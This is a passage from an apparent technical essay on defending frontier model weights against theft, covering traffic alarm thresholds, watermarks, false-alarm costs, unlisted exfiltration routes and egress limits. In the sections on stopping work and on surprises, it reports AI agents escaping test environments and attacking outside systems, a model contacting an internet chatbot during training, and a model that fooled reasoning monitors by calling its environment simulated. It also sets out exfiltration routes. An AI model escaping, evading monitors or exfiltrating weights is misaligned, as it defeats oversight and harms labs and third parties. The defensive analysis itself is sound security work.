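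The effect is larger if the windows are days and the file is 62.5 daily standard deviations. The thief then doubles the speed to 0.67σ a day and finishes in 93 days if no alarm sounds. The chance of success is 40%, and by then the model has lost half its value, so the expected prize is 19% of the model's original value. The 90-day half-life is a rough guess, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.998 per six hours, compared with 0.9 in the Google Drive case study.

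### Marks that identify a stolen copy

A lab can also try to make a stolen copy less useful by adding a forensic watermark, a hidden message in the weights that the lab can read back later. The compression paper tested one that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the complete message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. The paper did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. It also reports no test after heavy compression, although it argues that thieves will compress the weights.

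The lab needs the suspect weights to read such a mark, but other methods work from a model's behaviour. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes models trained to show a statistical pattern in their answers on a secret topic or in a particular language. The owner can check for the pattern by asking the model questions. *EverTracer* (2025) tests whether a suspect model has memorised certain texts from its training. But *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) warns that even brief further training can erase a watermark in a model's choice of words.

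In the game, a watermark reduces the prize but doesn't change the chance of a successful theft. If the lab has a 50% chance of identifying the stolen copy, and the thief then loses everything gained from it, the expected prize is halved. The penalty needed for deterrence is also halved, from about $190 million to $95 million in the example with 16-fold compression.

This could matter to a criminal who hopes to sell the model or a company that wants to build a product on it. The theft is worth just as much to an intelligence service that runs the model in secret, because the lab can't examine the copy's weights or check its answers. If the copy surfaces, the recorded time and place can still help the lab find out how the thief got in.

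## What a false alarm costs a lab

In Caulfield's game, false alarms hurt the defender without helping the thief, so the game is not zero-sum. The simpler zero-sum methods that Durkota and colleagues could use with their 1% budget still work with little change if the lab knows how large the loss from false alarms is and the thief can't influence it, though both conditions are doubtful at a real lab.

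### A cost that only the lab controls

Let R(T, v) be the thief's expected haul at threshold T and speed v, and α(T) the false-alarm rate. If each unit of stolen data does harm c, and A is again the cost of inspecting after every window forever, the lab's total loss is

c·R(T, v) + A·α(T).

Adding a bonus of (A/c)·α(T) to the thief's payoff gives the thief no reason to change speed, because the bonus depends only on the lab's threshold. This holds whether the threshold is fixed or random. The thief's payoff becomes R(T, v) + (A/c)·α(T), which is the lab's loss divided by c. The new game is therefore zero-sum, apart from a change of units, and has the same equilibria as the original. Game theorists call two such games strategically equivalent.

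A lab can therefore use a linear program to find the best probabilities for choosing its threshold at random, even if it counts false alarms as losses. Its expected loss is the same in every equilibrium, and it neither gains nor loses by announcing those probabilities in advance.

The argument requires the thief's gain to be proportional to the harm the theft does to the lab. A penalty for getting caught removes this proportionality, because the thief loses something that the lab doesn't gain. That is probably why Lisý and colleagues, whose attacker faces a penalty, found that announcing the probabilities helped the defender. Caulfield's printed cost formula also fails the requirement, because it leaves out v. If v were restored, his game would meet the requirement, and a linear program could solve it.

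### A price or a budget

A lab can put a price on each false alarm or set a budget for how many it will accept. The earlier example with thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 GB shows how the two are related. Normal uploads exceed these thresholds in 1.8%, 1% and 0.2% of windows, and the thief replaces normal traffic with stolen data. Suppose that the lab measures the price of a false alarm by the amount of stolen data that would do equal harm. Its best choices are then:

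| Price of one false alarm | Best probabilities for 1, 2 and 4 GB | False-alarm rate | Thief's best haul per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 167 GB | 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.2% | 1 GB |
| 167 to 500 GB | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.6% | 2 GB |
| Above 500 GB | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.2% | 4 GB |

A lab with a budget of 0.6% would choose the probabilities in the second row without having to state how many gigabytes of stolen weights would be as bad as one false alarm. The 1% budget used earlier implies a value of exactly 167 GB, at which the lab is indifferent between the first two rows and any mixture of them. Every budget implies such a value, which a lab can use as a check. If losing 167 GB would be far worse than a wasted investigation, a budget of 1% is too small.

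A bad estimate affects the two methods differently. If the lab estimates the price at 160 GB and the true figure is 175 GB, it will have twice as many false alarms as it should. More closely spaced thresholds would make the jump smaller. With a budget, a bad estimate can still lead to too much theft or too little, but the number of alarms stays at a level the lab has planned for.

### When nearly every alarm is false

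In Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the cost of false alarms comes from what they do to the credibility of the real ones. Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the share of records that belong to an intrusion is 2 × 10⁻⁵. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

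P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(¬I)·P(A|¬I)],

where I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Even if the detector never misses an intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, the figure is about 2%. The detection rate matters much less: if it falls from 100% to 70%, the 66% becomes 58%.

Two intrusions a day is a great many compared with thefts of model weights. Consider a lab that monitors 1,000 links in hourly windows, or 24,000 windows a day. If its traffic follows a normal curve, 3σ alarms will produce 32 false alarms a day. The next table assumes one attempted theft a year, by a thief who adds 1σ an hour to a single link for up to a year:

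| Threshold | False alarms per year | Average time to a real alarm | Chance that the thief lasts a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 11,800 | 44 hours | practically zero | 1 in 11,800 |
| 4σ | 277 | 31 days | practically zero | 1 in 280 |
| 4.7σ | 11 | 387 days | 39% | 1 in 20 |
| 5.6σ | 0.09 | 54 years | 98% | 1 in 6 |

One false alarm a month therefore requires a threshold of about 4.7σ, which gives this thief a good chance of never setting off an alarm. If σ on the link is only 1 GB an hour, the thief takes 8.8 terabytes in a year, more than two copies of the 3.6-terabyte model. If theft happens once in ten years instead of once a year, the share of alarms that are real falls about tenfold in every row.

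These figures depend on the extreme tail of the normal curve, where real traffic is least likely to follow it. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values more often. If the lab's traffic followed that distribution with the same σ, an alarm set at 4.7σ would sound about 21 times a day. Reducing that to once a month would require a threshold of about 18σ.

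Much of the difficulty comes from testing each window separately. A CUSUM test instead adds up deviations across windows. If the windows are independent and normally distributed with a known mean, running a CUSUM on every link, tuned to a theft of 1σ an hour, would detect this thief after about a day on average, with one false alarm a month across all links.

### Investigators who stop believing the alarm

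Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate about half of all alarms being false. No one had tested this experimentally in computer security at the time, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would already have lost faith in the device at that rate. Axelsson also thought that if only a small share of alarms were real, the officer would learn to ignore alarms even with enough time to investigate every one.

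By that standard, a traffic alarm for weight theft would fail at every threshold in the table. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but raising it far enough to remove them also makes the alarm miss nearly all real thefts.

Suppose, more optimistically, that only the number of alarms matters. The lab's staff can properly investigate 32 alarms a day, as many as a 3σ threshold produces, and they pick at random if there are more. A 2.5σ threshold produces 149 a day, so they can investigate only 21% of them. If they could investigate every alarm properly, lowering the threshold would reduce the thief's expected haul from 87σ to 22σ on a single link with unlimited time. When they investigate only 21%, the haul is slightly over 100σ, so the lab has nearly five times as many alarms and no extra protection. If tired staff also investigate each alarm less well, the lower threshold helps the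 thief.

The game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one in this case, because the quality of investigations depends only on the lab's threshold. But the lab would need to measure how quickly that quality falls. The number of alarms that staff can investigate properly is also a sensible upper limit for a false-alarm budget.

A thief with ordinary customer accounts could cause false alarms by requesting enough legitimate output to push a link over its threshold. If staff can handle 32 alarms a day, about 290 extra ones would reduce the chance of a proper investigation to 10% and let the thief steal roughly ten times as much. The harm false alarms do to the lab would then depend on the thief's actions, so the imaginary bonus would no longer be the same for all the thief's options. The equivalence fails unless the thief values the disruption exactly as much as it hurts the lab.

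Axelsson cites a 1948 source advising intruders to tackle an alarm system while the building is in normal use, when guards are accustomed to false alarms. For a thief of model weights, the equivalent might be the day of a product launch, when traffic is high and analysts expect alarms.

### Machines that check the alarms

Labs can give part of the work to AI. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models examined tens of millions of sessions by the company's coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions produced moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, and none reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, from at most roughly one session in 10,000. The monitor looks for misbehaviour by AI agents rather than unusual traffic, but it shows that a lab can reduce a very large number of events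 to a manageable number of alerts.

Many of the 1,000 alerts came from deliberate tests. A lab could use simulated thefts in the same way to keep analysts attentive. At a 4σ threshold, the lab with 1,000 links has about five false alarms a week, so adding five simulated thefts a week that set off the alarm would make about half the alarms worth catching. The tests would also measure how often investigators find a thief, which strongly affects the best threshold.

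OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a later system with several stages. Detectors that use little computing power examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Reviewing traffic alarms in several stages could help too. Suppose an automated investigator dismisses 99% of the false alarms from a 3σ threshold and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones. Staff would then see a false alarm about every three days, and the thief who adds 1σ an hour would be caught after 49 hours on average. Without the investigator, keeping false alarms that rare would require a threshold of 4.2σ, and catching the thief would take 61 days on average. The investigator needs evidence besides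 the volume of traffic, such as which program opened the connection. As with human analysts, its mistakes also have to be independent of each other.

### What it costs to stop work

How much a false alarm disrupts a lab depends mostly on what the lab does before it knows the alarm is false. OpenAI's August 2026 procedure covers alerts about how AI models behave in training and testing. A top-priority alert summons the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If a traffic alarm followed the same rule, investigating 32 false alarms a day could take up to 16 hours. If staff failed to clear one in a hundred in time, the lab would pause some activity about every three days.

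OpenAI has had much longer interruptions. In July 2026, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, though work on products for customers continued. When it described these measures in August, it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It said the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that outside experts estimate the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million.

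OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that all inference for those models had stopped, so nobody was running them. Because the pause was a response to a real event, it shows how disruptive a true alarm can be. A false alarm would be as disruptive only if the lab took as long to rule out a serious breach.

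The first hours of that incident also suggest that people are reluctant to stop work. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after 2.5 hours. In that time, a thief with a 3.2-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a 3.6-terabyte model.

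OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if the central system itself fails. This is safer than letting the work continue without control, but an ordinary fault can then cause the same interruption as a false alarm.

An automatic shutdown would remove the human delay but could cut off paying customers. Suppose the lab's service earns $20 billion a year, or about $2.3 million an hour, and the weights are worth $200 million. With a 4σ threshold and one attempted theft a year, an alarm has a 1 in 280 chance of being real. A shutdown that stops the theft would then save about $720,000 per alarm on average, so the lab should not shut down the whole service for an hour. Doing so at every alarm would cost $630 million a year for the 277 false ones. Stopping only the affected link, one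 of 1,000, would cost about $2,300 per alarm, which is well worth it.

If a false alarm takes half an hour of an analyst's time at $100 an hour, it costs $50. If it leads to an investigation on the scale of the one in July, it costs millions. In the earlier formula for a single link, making a false alarm 100,000 times more expensive raises the best threshold from 2σ to about 3.9σ. This cuts the false-alarm rate by a factor of nearly 500, but increases the amount a thief can expect to steal by a factor of more than 200. A lab can narrow the range of possible costs by deciding in advance how it will respond to each kind of alarm and recording what its investigations cost.

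### How often anyone tries

A lab can measure its false alarms, but it can't measure attempted thefts of its model weights in the same way. No theft of a frontier lab's model weights appears to have been publicly confirmed.

The best-documented attempts to copy frontier models use distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers without the weights ever leaving the lab. In September 2026, US agencies accused six AI firms based in China of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. The accusations are evidence that organisations want what these models can do, but not of how many would also try to steal the weights. Distillation may even make theft less attractive by offering a cheaper substitute.

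Even with no confirmed thefts, the record limits the estimated theft rate a little. Three leading labs over four years make 12 lab-years. If every successful theft became public, a rate above one per lab every four years would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no cases in that time. But labs may keep a theft secret or fail to notice it, and if only one in five becomes public, the limit rises to 1.25 per lab per year. The record doesn't show how many attempts failed, and it sets no lower limit on the rate, since one theft in a thousand years would fit it just as well.

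The best threshold rises as attempts become rarer. Suppose 3σ is the best threshold for a link if somebody tries to steal the weights once a year. If attempts come only once a century, the best threshold is about 3.7σ. This small increase cuts false alarms by a factor of 11 but lets a thief take nine times as much.

Better records would not settle the matter, because few past attempts may mean either that few people want the weights or that the old thresholds deterred those who do. If the thresholds deterred them, a lab that raised its threshold because theft seemed rare would encourage more theft.

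A lab does not need to estimate how often theft occurs to divide a fixed false-alarm budget among its links, because the thresholds that minimise the thief's best haul do not depend on that frequency. The frequency still matters when the lab decides how large the budget should be and how many investigators to pay for.

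## Routes the defender has not listed

A lab can divide its false-alarm budget among its links without knowing how often thieves try, but it has to know which links exist. The games so far all start from a list of routes out, and a thief may know a route that isn't on it.

### Why an equilibrium needs the whole list

In Caulfield's equilibrium, the thresholds make both routes equally good for the thief, but only routes that have a threshold can be balanced this way. Any Nash equilibrium has the same limit, because it is defined only over the strategies in the model.

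In Caulfield's main example, the thief expects to get 1.10 of the 20 units of data, or 5.5%. A route the defender has overlooked is therefore better for the thief than both listed routes if it yields more than 5.5% of the data on average.

Some models explicitly assume that the defender knows every route. In a security game from *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), the defender knows the graph of possible attacks and can list every path the attacker might be on. The attacker may change paths at any time, but only to one the defender has already listed.

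Solving the game in Caulfield's model will not reveal a route that nobody put into it, but a new route is easy to add once somebody has thought of it. He suggests, for example, that a link with very little normal traffic could represent theft through DNS.

### How one open route leads to absurd advice

Suppose Caulfield's network has a third way out that nobody monitors and that can carry all 20 units. A thief who knows about this route will use it and get everything. The thresholds on the other routes no longer affect the theft, but they still produce false alarms. The defender's best response is to use the loosest threshold available, 2.8σ, on every link, which gives one fourteenth as many false alarms as 1.8σ. Switching the alarms off would be better still, but the model does not allow it.

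The calculation is correct, so the problem must lie in its premises:

- The thief takes the route that pays best.
- Every thief knows about the open route and can use it.
- A thief uses only one route.
- The lab can neither close the open route nor start to monitor it.
- An alarm is useful only for stopping theft on its own link.

It is sensible to keep assuming that the thief takes the best route, because a lab should not rely on thieves making mistakes. Whether a thief can use several routes depends on what each route can carry.

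The assumption that the lab is helpless is harder to accept. The lab could include the route in its model only if it knew about it, and then it would close the route or put an alarm on it. In practice, a lab may suspect that it has overlooked something without knowing what. An intruder may also set off an alarm by testing a monitored link before finding the open one, and investigating that alarm may reveal both the intruder and the open route.

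The assumption that every thief knows the route is the one most clearly worth rejecting. Keeping it for now shows how much damage one open route does in the worst case.

### A lower limit on what the thief gets

Let v be the amount a thief can expect to take by an unlisted route, after allowing for its own risks and limits. Let h_r(T) be the thief's best expected haul on listed route r when the lab uses the set of thresholds T. A thief who knows all the routes and uses one of them gets

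max(v, h_1(T), …, h_m(T)) ≥ v.

No choice of thresholds, fixed or random, can reduce the thief's haul below v. Once every listed route yields v or less, stricter thresholds add only false alarms.

The next table applies this to the earlier example of a single link with hourly windows and unlimited time. The unlisted route is worth 50σ to the thief.

| Threshold on the link | False alarms per year | Best haul on the link | Best haul with the unlisted route |
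|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 199 | 7σ | 50σ |
| 2.5σ | 54 | 22σ | 50σ |
| 2.8σ | 22 | 49σ | 50σ |
| 3σ | 12 | 87σ | 87σ |

Setting the threshold below about 2.8σ causes more false alarms, and the thief still gets 50σ. To find its best threshold, the lab can calculate the threshold that would be best if the unlisted route didn't exist and the threshold at which the link yields exactly v, then use the higher one.

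A thief who can use both routes gets v + h(T) instead. Every reduction in h(T) then helps the lab as much as before, so its best threshold does not change. A thief could gain from using both routes if the unlisted one gives access to only some of the data. A thief who can get a complete copy of the weights by the unlisted route has no reason to risk the monitored link.

### When only some thieves know the route

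Now suppose that a share ρ of thieves know the unlisted route and the rest have to use the link. As before, let c be the harm done by each σ of stolen data, A the cost of inspecting after every window forever, and α(T) the false-alarm rate. As long as the link yields less than v, the lab's expected loss is

c[ρv + (1 − ρ)h(T)] + A·α(T).

The term ρv does not depend on the threshold, so the lab faces the same problem as before, except that theft on the link counts for only 1 − ρ times as much. This has the same effect as making theft rarer, which raises the best threshold only a little, as the previous section showed.

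Take a lab for which 2σ would be the best threshold if there were no unlisted route:

| Share of thieves who know the route | Best threshold if the route is worth 50σ | Best threshold if the route has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2σ | 2σ |
| 50% | 2.15σ | 2.15σ |
| 90% | 2.5σ | 2.5σ |
| 99% | 2.8σ | 2.9σ |
| All | 2.8σ | No alarm |

The absurd advice appears only in the bottom row. If even one thief in a hundred has to use the link, the lab should keep its alarm, no matter how much the others can steal by the unlisted route.

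Closing an unlisted route reduces the lab's loss far more than adjusting the alarm threshold to account for it. If half of all thieves know a route worth 50σ, moving the threshold from 2σ to 2.15σ reduces the lab's total loss by the equivalent of 0.5σ of stolen data, while closing the route reduces it by 21σ.

The comparison changes for a thief who needs the whole file. Suppose 5% of thieves know an unlisted route that is certain to work, and the other 95% use the link. With a file of 1,000σ and a 3σ threshold, those using the link succeed once in 100,000 attempts, so nearly all the risk comes from the unlisted route. Halving the share of thieves who know that route halves the risk, while a stricter threshold achieves almost nothing. But if thieves can compress the file 16-fold, those using the link succeed 49% of the time, and the overall chance of theft is 52%. Lowering the threshold to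 2.5σ then reduces that chance to 11%, while halving the share who know the unlisted route reduces it only to 50%.

### RAND's catalogue of attacks

The more complete a lab's list, the less it has to worry about v. In the report that defined the five security levels, RAND also compiled a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal model weights. It divided them into nine categories:

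| Category | Number of vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion | 5 |

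Most of these give a thief access to the weights but not a way to get them out. A thief with a stolen password might still have to send the file across a monitored link. Others, such as finding a less secure copy elsewhere or carrying the data out of the building, avoid that link.

RAND compiled its catalogue of attack methods from the literature and interviews with 32 experts. It included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several of them reported uses that were not public. These rules leave out anything that no expert had seen or imagined. RAND said the catalogue was not exhaustive and assumed that other methods exist, particularly among states. Many of its national security interviewees said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

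The experts also rated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. They rated eight of the 38 methods as probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. This supports the idea that only some thieves know or can use a given route, so a traffic threshold may still stop a criminal group even if an intelligence service can get around it. But the ratings are a poor basis for an exact value of ρ, because the experts disagreed more about the strongest attackers than the weaker ones, and more about physical, supply chain and human methods than about ordinary hacking.

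### People, providers and hardware

RAND's interviewees agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An insider might use an approved transfer or know of a copy that the monitoring team has forgotten. Insiders also differ in their access, so an employee who can read the weights has options that a colleague in another department does not.

Someone who carries the weights out on a storage device bypasses any measure of network traffic. The 3.6-terabyte model in the earlier examples fits on a single portable drive, so a lab that relies on the size of its weights for protection also has to control who can attach and remove storage devices.

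Labs often run their models on rented computers, which gives other organisations some access. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the model's owner controls the software but the cloud provider controls the building, the servers and the connections between chips. Other customers may use neighbouring machines. The weights stay in the chips' memory while the service runs, so someone with access to the hardware might copy them without using a connection the lab monitors.

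Confidential computing, which isolates a program from the machine's operator, reduces this risk. According to Jain and colleagues, it encrypts data moving between protected components and controls access to the chips' memory, but leaves the weights in that memory unencrypted. It also adds about 10–20% to response times. Their own defence shuffles the weights in memory to make a raw copy harder to reassemble. They present this as a way to make theft require more effort, and it does not protect against someone who takes over the software that runs the model.

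Weights can also leak through anyone else who holds a legitimate copy. RAND counts at least one, and possibly two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Meta had shared its weights with outside researchers, so an alarm on Meta's own network could not have covered every copy.

### Copying abilities through permitted use

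RAND's catalogue also includes distillation, in which an attacker trains their own model on the answers of the lab's model. The attacker doesn't need to break into the lab's network, because the lab sends those answers to what looks like an ordinary customer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax generated over 13 million of them. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee about similar activity by DeepSeek employees.

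If the average answer was 8 kilobytes, 16 million answers would come to 128 gigabytes, less than 4% of the 3.6-terabyte model, so a threshold on total traffic would probably not have revealed the campaigns. Anthropic recognised them because many accounts sent repetitive requests aimed at the same few abilities. It then used internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies to identify those responsible.

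Later figures were higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. A route game predicts this response when the defender closes one path and leaves another open.

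Distillation produces an imitation of the model, so for most thieves it is worth less than the weights. If it provides 30% of their value at little risk, a thief who can do only one of the two will prefer to steal the weights when the chance of success is above 30%. For the compressed file in the previous example, the chance falls below 30% at a threshold of about 2.8σ. A thief who can do both will still want whatever value the weights would add. A lab therefore shouldn't relax its traffic alarms just because competitors are already distilling its models.

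Some of a lab's secrets are too small for any traffic alarm to detect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. An outsider can learn some of this knowledge from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and it could help a competitor build its own model without a copy of the lab's.

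### How three surprises came to light

Two recent incidents at Anthropic and an older case at Google provide evidence about how organisations discover access they had not expected. No weights left the lab in the Anthropic incidents, and the files stolen in the Google case were documents about AI technology.

**Test environments with internet access.** When OpenAI disclosed its July 2026 breakout, Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises. An outside company had built the test environments, and neither it nor Anthropic knew that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not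 noticed the intrusions.

The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, after coming across further test runs with internet access while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The incidents show that a connection can stay open for months while everyone responsible believes it is closed. They are not evidence that a thief could have taken weights this way, because the environments had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

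**Contractors with unauthorised access.** The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April 2026 alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data.

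A separate failure on the same contractor platforms had left safety filters off for 11 months. Anthropic acknowledged that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In the game's terms, the platforms were missing from the defender's list of routes. The Next Web also quotes the company as saying that finding the filter problem points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A lab could likewise raise its estimate of how many unlisted routes remain each time it discovers one.

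**Trade secrets at Google.** The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding on 14 counts for stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology. According to the indictment, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing, then searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier copying. Several thousand pages, even at a megabyte each, would be only about a thousandth the size of the 3.6-terabyte model, so the case provides little evidence about whether a traffic alarm would catch someone copying weights.

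In each case, the organisation found the problem by following up information from outside and searching its records. These cases are a biased test of alarms, because attempts that an alarm stops early are less likely to become public. But they suggest that a lab should keep detailed logs, make it easy for outsiders to report problems, and check its own systems when another lab discloses a failure. In the contractor case, discovery took weeks and containment took only another 90 minutes, so faster discovery would have helped far more than a faster response.

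### Planning for a route nobody can describe

Game theorists have several ways to model incomplete knowledge, and they give very different advice about an unlisted route.

In a robust game, each uncertain quantity has a range, and each player prepares for the worst case. Suppose the lab thinks that an unlisted route could be worth between 0 and 50σ. Whatever threshold the lab chooses, its loss is greatest if every thief can use a route worth 50σ. Planning for that case leads again to a threshold of 2.8σ or, if the lab sets no upper limit on v, to switching off the alarm. Extreme caution about the unlisted route therefore leads the lab to neglect the listed one. Robust methods are better suited to uncertainty about the listed routes, such as the true σ of a link.

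In a Bayesian game, the lab assigns probabilities to different types of thief. It can account for a route without describing it by estimating how many thieves have a better option and how much that option is worth. These estimates will be rough, but an error often does limited harm. In the example in the table of shares above, if the lab thinks 50% of thieves know the route and the true share is 90%, its threshold is only about 0.3σ too low, though it will have more than twice as many false alarms as it should.

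A lab that doesn't want to guess the probabilities can use minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the loss from a chosen threshold and the loss the lab would have had if it had known the facts. The lab chooses the threshold whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the same lab, with regret measured as an equivalent amount of stolen data, the results are:

| Threshold | Regret if no thief has another route | Regret if every thief has one worth 50σ |
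|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0 | 5.5σ |
| 2.3σ | 3.3σ | 2.2σ |
| 2.5σ | 10.5σ | 1.0σ |
| 2.8σ | 36σ | 0 |

The threshold with the smallest maximum regret is about 2.3σ, and it hardly changes if the unlisted route has no limit. Against a thief with an unlimited route, the lab's regret is only the loss from its useless false alarms, whereas a loose threshold lets a thief without such a route take far more. Minimax regret therefore avoids the absurd advice. However, it depends on the lab's estimate of the harm from false alarms, and it treats the two extreme cases alike even if one is much more likely.

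Games with unawareness come closest to the actual problem. Each player's view of the game may leave out some of the other's moves. The lab sets its thresholds to balance the routes it knows, and the thief, who sees both those thresholds and a route the lab has missed, takes that route. Such a model can explain why a defender who reasons correctly is still surprised, and how the defender's strategy changes after the discovery. The lab cannot use the model to find the missing route, because only someone who already knows the full game can write the model down. Some versions let a player suspect that the opponent has a move the player can't describe. To choose a threshold, the lab must then estimate what that move is worth and how likely it is, as in the Bayesian game.

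### Making the list shorter

A lab can also redesign its network so that fewer routes exist. If all outbound data has to cross a single boundary, a thief who finds an overlooked path between two internal machines still has to pass the monitor there. Caulfield similarly suggests grouping devices and modelling only the connections between the groups, to keep the calculations manageable.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recommend limiting how many people, acting alone, can reach the weights. Researchers would do their normal work through interfaces that the lab can make more secure.

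If a network blocks traffic unless a rule permits it, a route the lab has forgotten stays closed, whereas it would stay open in a network that allows traffic by default. The lab's list of exceptions is then also its list of network routes. Blocking by default works only if the rules are enforced everywhere. Anthropic acknowledged that its security programme had overlooked its model evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that these had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to check that configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision.

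A boundary of this kind does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or a cloud provider from accessing the hardware. It also has to let the model's answers through, including any that customers use for distillation or that contain hidden data, so a limit on total volume has to be high enough to allow them.

Searching for overlooked routes works best if the searchers don't share the designers' assumptions. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, the monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the incident the company found most worrying, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. For tests of safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack a defence from those who build it and giving the attackers full knowledge of how it works. A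 lab could test its traffic monitoring the same way, by asking an independent team to get a harmless file as large as the weights out of the network without setting off an alarm.

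## Hard limits on outbound data

A lab that sends all its outbound traffic across one boundary can also set an egress limit there, a hard cap on how much data leaves per hour or per day. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an alarm, the theft continues, but the limit still blocks any data above the cap.

Let S be the size of the stolen file after compression, and L the limit. However skilled the thief is, copying the file across the boundary takes at least

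t_min = S/L.

With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, stealing a 3.6-terabyte model takes at least 36 days. A lab can rely on this formula without estimating the thief's payoffs or the shape of the traffic curve. It only has to know the model's size, S, and the daily limit, L, and must make sure that the weights can't leave by another route.

If a limit on outbound data is too low, customers have to wait for answers or go without them, whereas an alarm threshold that is too low wastes investigators' time.

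### Greenblatt's proposal

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed protecting model weights by limiting outbound data. Emails and source code are small, but a model's weights may be about as large as all the text the model ever writes. Greenblatt argues that if a lab expected its best model to generate vastly more tokens than it had read in training, the lab would do better to spend more on training. The tokens generated should therefore be at most 100 times the training tokens, and perhaps far fewer. A lab that optimises for capability alone trains on about 20 tokens per parameter.

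The lab can then reduce what it sends out. Users already have their own questions, and the model's intermediate reasoning can often stay inside. For the answers, Greenblatt suggests arithmetic coding, a compression method that spends few bits on predictable tokens:

1. An outer data centre receives a question and forwards it to an inner one, the only place that holds the weights.
2. The strong model writes an answer there.
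3. A weaker model, which the lab could afford to lose, calculates a probability for each token of the answer. A token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 90% costs 0.15 bits.
4. The inner data centre sends these bits to the outer one, which runs the same weak model to recover the exact answer.

Greenblatt thought an average of 0.1 bits per token was plausible in an optimistic case. At that rate, a short book for everyone on Earth would be 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size Greenblatt assumed for a future GPT-6. Fabien Roger tested the idea on small models and got below 1 bit per token. Reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

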